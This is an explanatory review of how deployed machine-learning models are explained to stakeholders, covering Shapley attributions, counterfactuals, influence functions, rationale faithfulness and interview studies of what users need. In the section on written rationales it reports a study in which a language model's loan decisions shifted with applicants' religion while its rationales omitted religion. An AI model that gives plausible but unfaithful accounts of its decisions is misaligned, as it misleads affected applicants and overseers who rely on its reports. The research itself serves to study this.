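# What stakeholders need from explanations of deployed machine-learning systems

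## What it means to explain a deployed model

Explainable machine learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain to people why a model behaves as it does. Organisations now use models to score loan applications, flag suspicious payments and suggest diagnoses, and many of these models are black boxes. Rudin (2018) uses that term in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for a model that is too complicated for any person to follow or whose owner keeps its workings secret.

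A bank uses a model to score loan applicants between 0 and 1, based only on their income and existing debt. It approves scores of 0.50 and above, and refuses an applicant who scores 0.40. She wants to know why, whether the bank has her figures right, and what she would have to change. The loan officer, who can override the model, wants to know whether it is wrong in this case. The engineer who maintains the model worries that a fault in the data could be spoiling thousands of other scores too. The bank's supervisor is less concerned with this applicant than with whether the bank understands and controls its model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, treats the difficulty of explaining complex models as a serious problem for both banks and regulators.

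These questions raise two issues. The first is whether people should get a single fixed explanation that they cannot question, or an exchange in which their questions, objections and corrections shape what comes next. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people explain things to one another as part of a conversation. He describes explanation as both a product and a social process. The second issue is how to tell whether an explanation tool serves its user, since an explanation can satisfy people and still mislead them.

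### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues found in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) that organisations most often use a version based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the gap between an applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee built the popular tool SHAP on the Shapley value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

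Suppose the average score is 0.70. Someone who knows only her income would expect a score of 0.60, and someone who knows only her debt would expect 0.55. With both known, the score is 0.40. The method reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected score. The size of the move depends on the order, so the method averages it over all orders.

| Order of revealing | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
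|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.175 |

The two averages sum to −0.30, which is exactly the drop from 0.70 to 0.40. For a set N of n inputs the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

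where v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known.

"Only income known" could mean the average score of people who earn what she earns, or the average score when her income is paired with debts drawn from the whole pool of applicants. The software paper *shapr* (2025) calls the resulting values conditional and marginal Shapley values, respectively. It warns that marginal values can mislead when inputs are strongly related, because computing them involves running the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as an income of £30,000 a year with the debts of someone earning £200,000.

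Conditional Shapley values also have a problem with redundant inputs, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows. If the bank's data included a second column that copied the debt figure, no applicant's score would change. But for this loan, the paper's formula would now give income −0.133 and each debt column −0.083, so income would go from the smaller contribution to the largest. An applicant who asked for the main reason would get a different answer because the bank had recorded debt twice. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an input that matters to the prediction gets a value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

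Even a sound attribution may not explain what the applicant wants to know. According to Kumar and colleagues, Shapley values explain why the score differs from the average. She wants to know why she fell short of 0.50 and what to do about it. The figure −0.175 does not indicate how much debt she should pay off, and in general the sign of an attribution does not show whether to raise or lower an input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-input model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with an average output of 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the attribution is +2, but raising x further lowers the score.

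*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that have two properties, both of which SHAP has. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and when the model is a sum of separate effects, one per input, each input is credited only with its own effect. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who has only such attributions cannot be sure of beating random guessing on whether raising an input would raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple linear models, where attributions work well. The paper recommends deciding what you want to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs to find out.

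### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation does this for one particular question. It is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea for machine learning with a refused loan of their own: the applicant earned £30,000, and with £45,000 the lender would have said yes. Bhatt and colleagues write the search as an optimisation. Given an input x, a model's decision f and a measure of distance d, find the input c that solves

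$$\min_{c}\; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x)$$

In words, find the nearest applicant whom the bank would have treated differently.

Which change counts as "nearest" depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the applicant would get her loan with either £15,000 more income or £8,000 less debt. Measured in pounds, the debt change is nearer. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input typically varies among people. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, the distances become 1.5 for income and 2 for debt, so the bank would tell her to earn more.

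An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that a careless choice of distance measure can give bad results. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for small changes to each student's data that would give an average prediction. With raw squared distances, the search produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. After rescaling, it left grade averages alone and changed exam scores. It also changed the race of every black student in the examples to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. A counterfactual can therefore give someone grounds to contest a decision as well as a target to aim at. Wachter and colleagues intend counterfactuals for both purposes, and for helping people understand decisions.

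The refused applicant can easily understand the output, and she could check it by applying again with the new figure. But it doesn't show whether she can earn £15,000 more (the question of recourse), or whether the bank will still be using the same model when she does. Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals usually exist, and often prefer giving a varied set to giving only the closest one. The output is less useful to the loan officer, because knowing where the boundary lies doesn't help in judging whether it is in the right place.

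### Training examples and documentation

Another approach traces the score back to the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each past borrower in turn would take far too long, so they calculate how the model's parameters would shift if one example counted very slightly more, then extrapolate to removing it. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining.

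For the loan, this method would list the past borrowers whose records most affected the applicant's score. An engineer could use the list to find a wrongly recorded default. The applicant could do very little with strangers' records, even if privacy rules let her see them. The list may also have little to do with her in particular. An insurer interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues found that many of the most influential drivers were outliers who affected the predictions for everyone.

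Documentation is a more basic kind of explanation. It records where the training data came from, how the developers built and tested the model, and what they intended it for. Bhatt and colleagues count it as part of transparency. It comes closest to answering the supervisor's question, but it is nearly useless for explaining why this one applicant got 0.40.

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, as the Shapley table and the £45,000 counterfactual do. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by averaging the size of each input's attribution over all applicants. Neither can replace the other, because debt might have the largest average attribution across the bank's customers but hardly matter for a particular person who owes very little.

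### Written rationales and faithfulness

If the bank uses a large language model to assess applications, it can prompt the model to explain its assessment in ordinary prose, and might get a paragraph about the applicant's high debt-to-income ratio. Of the outputs discussed so far, this looks most like what an applicant or a loan officer would want, so they may accept it even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

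In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on such an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

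An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reasons. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input, but it can still be faithful enough for its intended use.

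In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that shifted decisions but seldom appeared in the models' written rationales. In one pair, which differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Its rationales described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval, and neither mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

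Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable result with a different test. If an explanation is faithful, they reason, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had five other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and measured the improvement as a share of the improvement possible:

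$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An observer whose accuracy rises from 80% to 84% has gained 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, which counts as a 20% gain. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly.

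The two findings are compatible because rationales are informative on average, though a rationale can still omit what decided a particular case. The average may be good enough for the bank's engineer to work with, but the applicant has only her own case and cannot tell whether its rationale is misleading.

It is unclear how far better models will solve this problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to propose edits that would change their own answers, and found that the share of edits that worked rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved with size in two families of open models, steadily in one and less consistently in the other, but they saw no clear trend among proprietary models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model given the same application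 twice may return different decisions and different reasons, which undermines tests that assume a model behaves the same way each time.

### Models simple enough to read

Attributions, counterfactuals and lists of influential examples are all explanations added afterwards to a model that people cannot read. Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would itself be the model, making the original unnecessary, so an added explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a bank's explanation agrees with its model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody knows which ones. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history alone, but because both correlate with race in the data,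 an explanation that used race could still match its predictions fairly well.

This argument applies most strongly to explanations that imitate the whole model. A correctly computed counterfactual, such as "if £45,000 is entered, the model approves", is true, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves on other inputs.

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. She disputes many developers' assumption that this reduces accuracy on structured data, which means tables with meaningful columns like income and debt. Recent results support her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared black-box models with an explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each input and adds the curves up. On health-survey data, the readable model scored 0.8430 and the best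 black box scored 0.8440. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the black box took more than 19 minutes. These results come from health data rather than lending, but *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) identifies the same kind of model as promising for lenders.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model is readable without checking. Researchers once regarded attention weights, the numbers by which a language model weights parts of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Such a mistake is much less likely with only two inputs and two curves, and the supervisor could inspect the bank's entire lending rule. The loan officer would still need to know whether this applicant differs from the past borrowers in a way that the model's inputs don't record.

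## Who the stakeholders are and what counts as a need

The people who may need a model explained are usually grouped by role. Developers train, test or maintain the model. Professional users make decisions with its output at work, and affected people are the subjects of those decisions. Oversight bodies, such as regulators, courts and internal audit teams, check the system.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that role labels mix up what a person knows with what she is trying to do. A doctor and a patient could both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model. The doctor decides what to prescribe and the patient decides whether to accept it, but they probably need different explanations because only the doctor has medical training. Some researchers instead sort people from novice to expert, which puts the patient at the bottom even though she may know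 better than anyone whether her symptoms are recorded correctly.

### Sorting by knowledge and goals

Suresh and colleagues describe knowledge and goals separately. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, and personal knowledge from experience, including the values of a person's culture. Each type can concern machine learning, the domain of the data (such as medicine or lending) or the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings. For a lending model, the nine combinations might look like this:

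| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using a modelling toolkit | A feel for which settings work |
| Lending | Theories of credit risk | Running credit checks | Having had a loan refused |
| Milieu | The history of lenders shunning whole neighbourhoods | Everyday use of voice assistants and recommendation systems | Living in such a neighbourhood |

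Stakeholders' goals come in three levels. The top level is understanding the model and trusting it, which build up over time. The middle level has seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, working out how to act on its output, justifying an action to someone else, finding out how one's data is used, learning about the domain, and contesting a decision. The lowest level has five more specific activities, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. The same activity can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination helps an applicant contest a refusal and helps a loan officer decide whether to follow the model.

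Suresh and colleagues used these categories to code 58 papers on explanation. Improving the model and justifying an action each appeared in 21 papers, but contesting a decision appeared in only 7 and finding out how one's data is used in 6. The papers on those last two objectives mostly made legal arguments for them rather than building tools. The coding shows that the categories are broad enough to describe the literature, but not that someone with a given kind of knowledge will do better with a given explanation.

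### Three hard cases

A doctor who also trains the model she uses is both a developer and a professional user, but these roles don't determine what to show her. When she is improving the model, she needs to find groups of patients for whom it fails. While treating a patient, she has to decide whether to follow one prediction. Her programming skills don't change that need, though they may let her read a more technical explanation. In this case, her objectives are a better guide to what she needs than her roles. Her role still matters because a hospital that wants an independent check of the model should not rely on the person who built it.

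A caseworker who must justify a risk score to a family needs an explanation that helps her make her own decision and that she can pass on to them. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians wanted to know which inputs a model used, first to make sense of its predictions themselves and then to explain them to patients. The caseworker may be satisfied to see that "previous referrals" raised the score, but the family could reply that the referrals were unfounded. She would then need to know what the score would be without them. The label "professional user" suggests that she needs help only with her own decision, so sorting stakeholders by role would miss this need unless someone asked what else her job involved.

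The third case is a refused loan applicant who works in banking. She is an affected person by role, but her expertise is close to the loan officer's. She needs what any applicant with the same aim needs, such as the figures the bank used or a change that would get her the loan. Her knowledge affects the form of the answer, since nobody has to explain a debt-to-income ratio to her. It doesn't give her the loan officer's access to the lender's model or his power to override it, which come from his role.

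In all three cases, the person's task determines what information she needs, and her knowledge determines how to express it. Her role mostly determines her access, powers and duties. Role is still a convenient starting point, because people in the same role often have similar tasks.

### Needs, requests, preferences and satisfaction

A person needs information or a capability if they would do a given task worse without it. A task here is something like deciding on a loan or contesting a refusal, which is close to what Suresh and colleagues call an objective.

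Suppose the refused applicant plans to apply again in six months. She asks for the main reason for the refusal (a request) and would rather read a paragraph than a table (a preference). The bank sends a paragraph about her debt, and she feels the bank has treated her properly (satisfaction). She may still not know how much debt to pay off. For her task, she needs to know of a manageable change that would reverse the decision, whether or not she asked for one. If she were instead checking for mistakes, she would need the figures the bank entered for her.

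People can be wrong about what they need from an explanation. An experiment can test whether they need a piece of information by giving it to some people but not others and comparing how well they do. A need can also exist when nobody knows how to meet it. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* that designers should recognise a need whether or not they can satisfy it.

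This definition leaves open who chooses the task. An explanation that stops refused applicants from complaining might help the bank but not the applicants. Suresh and colleagues found papers that aimed to persuade the user, but they left persuasion out of their framework because the company imposes that aim on the user. The definition also doesn't cover every reason for explaining. The legal scholar Zarsky, whom they cite, holds that explaining a decision to the person it affects respects her autonomy. If so, the bank may owe an applicant its reasons even if she does nothing with them, and experiments on task performance can't show otherwise.

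Requests are also a poor guide because they tend to be incomplete. According to Miller, explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. "Why was I refused?" could mean "instead of approved", "instead of my colleague, who earns the same" or "when you approved me last year". The answers might be, respectively, a shortfall in income, a difference in debt and a change to the model. Applicants often don't state the foil, and Shapley values compare their score with the average score, whichever foil they had in mind.

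Miller also finds that people don't expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and cognitive biases affect which ones. Citing probabilities tends to be less effective than citing causes. Because explanation is social, a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary dialogue about a program that classifies arthropods. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider and not a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs. She then asks how the program counted them, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why the animal couldn't be an octopus, a doubt that her first question alone would not have revealed.

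### Whether satisfaction tracks understanding

Satisfaction would be a convenient measure of whether an explanation meets a need, because a short survey can capture it. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether satisfaction can distinguish a useful explanation from a "placebic" one, which looks like a reason but carries no new information. The idea of placebic explanations comes from an experiment by the psychologist Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

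The 189 participants had to choose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. One group of 63 got no explanation, another got placebic explanations and a third got "actionable" ones. When a single person should have waited until 70, the placebic group read only that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable group read that the person had a long lifespan and so should file later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten more scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

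| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

On the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). It also made smaller errors than the group without explanations, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.073). It earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The placebic explanations were about as useful as none. Yet the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

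This result mostly reflects how much people liked the agent, because two of the three statements averaged into the satisfaction score were about enjoying the agent or working with it. Participants also rated three statements about whether the explanations had helped. The actionable group's ratings on these were somewhat higher, but the study was too small to show either a difference (p = 0.091) or equivalence (p = 0.416). People may be better at judging whether an explanation helped them than their liking for the agent suggests.

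Shymanski and colleagues also found that satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with test error (r = −0.07). Participants who were more satisfied with the practice session tended to have lower error (r = −0.39), as did those who rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32). But participants gave these ratings after seeing their error on every test scenario, so they may simply have been reporting how well they had done. A refused applicant gets no such feedback before being surveyed on whether the explanation was clear.

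The participants were also novices learning from answers that were always correct, whereas a loan officer has to judge a model that might be wrong. The experiment shows that satisfaction cannot replace a test of understanding, but not that satisfaction is uninformative in every setting.

A different problem with people's ratings of their own understanding is that learning may lower them. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people question a researcher about one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for older people. Afterwards, four rated their understanding higher than before and six rated it lower. One whose rating fell said that talking had made her realise she didn't understand the system, so she may well have learned something.

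### How researchers find out what people need

Most evidence about needs comes from asking people. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, set out a procedure for this and tried it on a model that predicts patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. They interviewed nine doctors and research nurses. They first discussed how each participant assessed risk and how an AI system could help. Then they asked what questions the participant would want the system to answer, why, and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 per person.

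The follow-up questions help separate a request from a need. One participant asked which algorithm generated the predictions and why the developers had chosen it. The literal answer was a recurrent neural network, a type of model for sequences of data. But when she explained her question, she turned out to want to know what the model was likely to miss, so that she could tell when to rely more on her own experience.

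The next step is to group the questions and set priorities. Liao and colleagues suggest that a team could do this by counting how often each kind of question came up. That makes the process manageable, but how often people ask a question may not reflect how much the answer is needed, since a question that only one nurse thinks to ask could matter most for patients.

Interviewers who have limited access to users can work from a ready-made list of user questions. The best-known list comes from Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI* (Sarah Miller, not the Miller who wrote about contrastive explanation). *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes it as a representative work on what users need. Liao, Gruen and Miller began with existing explanation methods and wrote down the questions that each could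 answer. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, who listed questions that users of their products had asked or might ask, and went through the draft list on cards. The draft categories covered 124 of the 170 user questions from the interviews, and some of the other 46 led to additions, such as how the system will change over time.

The finished question bank has about 50 questions in nine main categories, plus a few others. The answers in this table follow the guide that Liao and colleagues published in 2021:

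| Category | Sample question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the source of the data? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What does the system output mean? | Documentation of the model's scope and use |
| Performance | What kind of mistakes is the system likely to make? | Accuracy figures and known limitations |
| How | What features does the system consider? | Global feature importance |
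| Why | Which features led to this prediction? | Feature attribution, or similar past cases |
| Why not | Why did the system predict P instead of Q? | Changes that would have led to Q |
| What if | What would the system predict if this feature changed? | The model's output for the altered input |
| How to be that | How should this case change to get a different prediction? | Counterfactual explanation |
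| How to still be this | How much could change without altering the prediction? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same result |

In the 2020 interviews, "why" questions, which typically followed a surprising result, ranked near the top. Several designers complained that the available tools could explain "why" but not "why not". One worked on shop inventory software. An attribution tool could show her users that a pair of jeans would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

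Watching people work is an alternative to interviewing them. Sipos and colleagues recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud as they searched museum collections with an image-retrieval system, without prompting them to ask for explanations. They compared the remarks with the question bank and found 11 questions it lacked, including who was responsible for the system, whether it learned from the user's own searches and what a particular button did. Such basic questions may have been missing because the designers interviewed in 2020 were speaking for their users.

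### What interviews miss, and what they find

People are unlikely to ask for a tool they have never seen. Only 3 of the 170 questions from the 2020 interviews were of the "what if" or "how to be that" kind. Few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and Liao and colleagues note that demand could change as people learn about them. When the cards prompted designers to consider such explanations, several saw uses for them, such as letting a supply-chain manager try out different scenarios. The low count is therefore weak evidence about whether counterfactuals would help. In the hospital project, people with more experience of AI asked more questions and more varied ones. Several of the people Schmude and colleagues interviewed felt that they were missing something important but couldn't say what.

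Giving people a list of questions creates the opposite problem, because it may lead them. Schmude and colleagues let participants ask whatever they liked for 15 minutes, then gave them a shortened version of the question bank for another 15. Participants asked most of their questions about the data, and all seven about how reliable the predictions were, only after seeing the list. Only then did they also ask 14 questions about what machine-learning terms meant, which the list itself had often prompted. The list always came second, so some of these questions might have come up anyway with more time. Participants said the list had drawn their attention to things they hadn't considered. They may have said so because it revealed real needs or because they were being agreeable, and the interviews don't show which. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) warns that asking people outright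 whether they want an explanation biases them towards yes, and instead used open questions about software participants had already used.

Researchers also rarely interview affected people. The question bank came from designers at one company, and its creators say it is not a complete analysis of what users need. Schmude and colleagues did recruit job-seekers and retired people, but neither system had made a decision about them, and the employment algorithm never went into use. Someone whose benefits depended on a score might ask very different questions. Access is part of the difficulty. Schmude and colleagues contacted many institutions that care for older people, and none wanted to take part.

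Interviews are still necessary, because an experiment can only measure performance on a task that somebody has already chosen. One designer in the 2020 interviews worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Her users needed to know the reason for a delay to decide what to do next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Another designer reported that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted, so even an accurate explanation could go unread if it took an extra step to open. A laboratory study that paid participants to read every explanation would not have detected that obstacle.

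## What developers and professional users report needing

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations to find out how companies and non-profits use explanations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools. They described the problems they had building and running models and discussed whether explanations would help. The other thirty or so described how their organisations already used explanations. Around half of this second group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

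The data scientists without tools described four needs, including debugging and monitoring. Most struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which groups of inputs it handled worst, and which input variables they could drop. One had 60 variables and suspected that five would be enough. Several also worried about monitoring whether incoming data still resembled the training data after deployment. One organisation could measure how far each variable had drifted, but wanted to know which of the drifting variables the model relied on.

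The other two needs, transparency and audit, arise because developers have to justify their models to other people. Transparency meant explaining decisions to customers and colleagues, for instance when a customer complained. Audit meant getting a model approved by the internal risk and legal teams, which review every deployed model at financial firms. Developers at these firms wanted to check how small changes to an input affected the output, since an unexpectedly large change can reveal an unstable model.

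The interviews may have encouraged these requests. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led this set of interviews, and the interviewers asked people whether explanations would help with the problems they had just described.

### Why explanations stayed with engineers

Organisations that already used explanations gave them mainly to the engineers who built the models. Of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and three served professionals who made decisions with a model's output (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). None served the people affected by the decisions. The paper's best-known conclusion, that explanations rarely reach "end users", obscures the difference between these professionals and the people affected because it uses the term for both groups.

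One firm in the study explains credit models for financial institutions. Before a launch, risk analysts review the Shapley values to check that the model relies on the inputs a human would use. Customer-support staff can use the same values to tell an applicant, for example, that her age accounted for 55% of the decision. That figure helps an analyst check whether the model relies too much on age, but it is of little use to the applicant, who cannot change her age.

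Another company detects drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a prediction, and found that a model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth. People often raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model had learned the wrong signal. But the engineers could not look through 100 million frames, and averaging the heatmaps produced nothing meaningful.

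An insurer hoped to use the most influential training examples to show customers how it priced drivers similar to them. Those examples turned out to be outliers, which were not useful for this purpose, and calculating influence was also too slow.

Bhatt and colleagues found several other reasons why explanations didn't reach people beyond engineers. Organisations treated domain experts' judgement as the standard of correctness, and explanations often conflicted with it, partly because models pick up correlations that aren't causal. An engineer can use such a conflict to look for a fault, but a customer would receive a reason that made no sense. Counterfactuals could propose changes impossible in practice, and some explanations risked exposing the training data. Many organisations had also never worked out what they wanted explanations for.

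More recent evidence suggests that the gap persists. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Feature attribution was still the most popular method, with 24 users. Twenty people had wanted to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Fifteen had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 15 didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good. The survey is too small to show how many organisations now give explanations to their customers. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommenders, also reports, from earlier research, that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development.

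### Explanation between colleagues

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists and engineers, at 20 companies. They found that much of the work of explaining a model happens between colleagues. They distinguished "builders", who develop the model; "breakers", such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, who look for faults in it; and "consumers", who use its output in their jobs.

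The work of explaining a model begins before the model exists. Developers at banks asked business analysts which inputs made sense, and some wrote documents with auditors to justify each one. While building a model, they tested it on cases where they knew what it should do and ranked its inputs by importance. One consultant found that the top few inputs were usually obvious and that the interesting ones began around fifth place. Many interviewees also thought it essential to compare a model with its earlier versions, but they had no standard tools for this.

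After deployment, a strange prediction may have little to do with the model. One interviewee described how a colleague had reused old parameters when the team was integrating a model into a larger system. It was hard to work out whether the fault lay in the model or the software around it, and then to find the right people to fix it. In such a case, a feature attribution could describe the model's behaviour accurately without revealing where the fault was.

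Many of the developers also needed explanations to win other people's trust, and this often took priority over other uses. One had spent years persuading audit, legal and fair-lending teams at large companies. Once those teams trusted his work, his own team could choose its models more freely and faced less demanding monitoring. But this trust may depend more on the people who explain the model than on how well it works. Another interviewee worried that when enough colleagues rush ahead with AI, others go along and build on assumptions that nobody has checked.

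A guarantee about how a model behaves can sometimes replace an explanation. One team constrained its model to follow rules that users expected to hold, such as that a higher exam score never counts against a candidate. An interviewee said this made users feel that they understood the model and could trust it. Unlike a feature attribution, the guarantee applies to every candidate, but it doesn't explain the model's score for any particular one.

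Developers build some models largely for the explanations. A data scientist at a social-media company built a model of which users would return, mainly to learn which features of the service brought them back. If the explanation is wrong, accurate predictions are of little use for that purpose.

### Whether developers can read the tools

The developers in these interviews described what they wanted from explanation tools, but not how well they could use them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They asked six data scientists which problems came up in their daily work, then planted six such problems in a dataset drawn from 1994 American census data. The task used a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

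Eleven people from a large technology company did the task. Five used SHAP charts, and the other six used a readable model made up of one curve per input. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or wanted more tests.

| Planted problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Ages of a tenth of the high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
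| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data proposed for use today | 10 |
| Only 20 misclassified people to suggest improvements from | 8 |

Participants did well on the last two, where the question pointed to the difficulty. The other four required them to notice something odd in the data or charts, and they did so in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet on average they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The replaced ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant noticed it and couldn't explain it, but concluded that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. This participant was using the readable model, so a readable model doesn't protect people who accept whatever they see.

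Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but not their confidence that the explanations were reasonable. Most participants rated the model as ready for deployment, and the rearrangement made no significant difference to that rating. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant in the charts of single predictions, and 1.9% in the charts of overall importance.

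People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Users of the readable model also did better than users of SHAP, though differences in how the two tools draw charts may explain part of the gap. Participants knew the data less well than they would know their own employer's, which probably made the planted problems harder to spot. Even so, the results weaken the survey evidence that explanations help. In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but the participants who accepted the spike at 38 might well have said the same.

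### When methods disagree

A developer who doubts one explanation can run a second method, but the two may give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most used SHAP or LIME. LIME tries small variations on an input and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the outputs.

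Nearly all of them thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless, because the methods measure different things. They cared about whether the same inputs ranked highest, in the same order and with the same sign. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of inputs that two explanations have in common among their top k:

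$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

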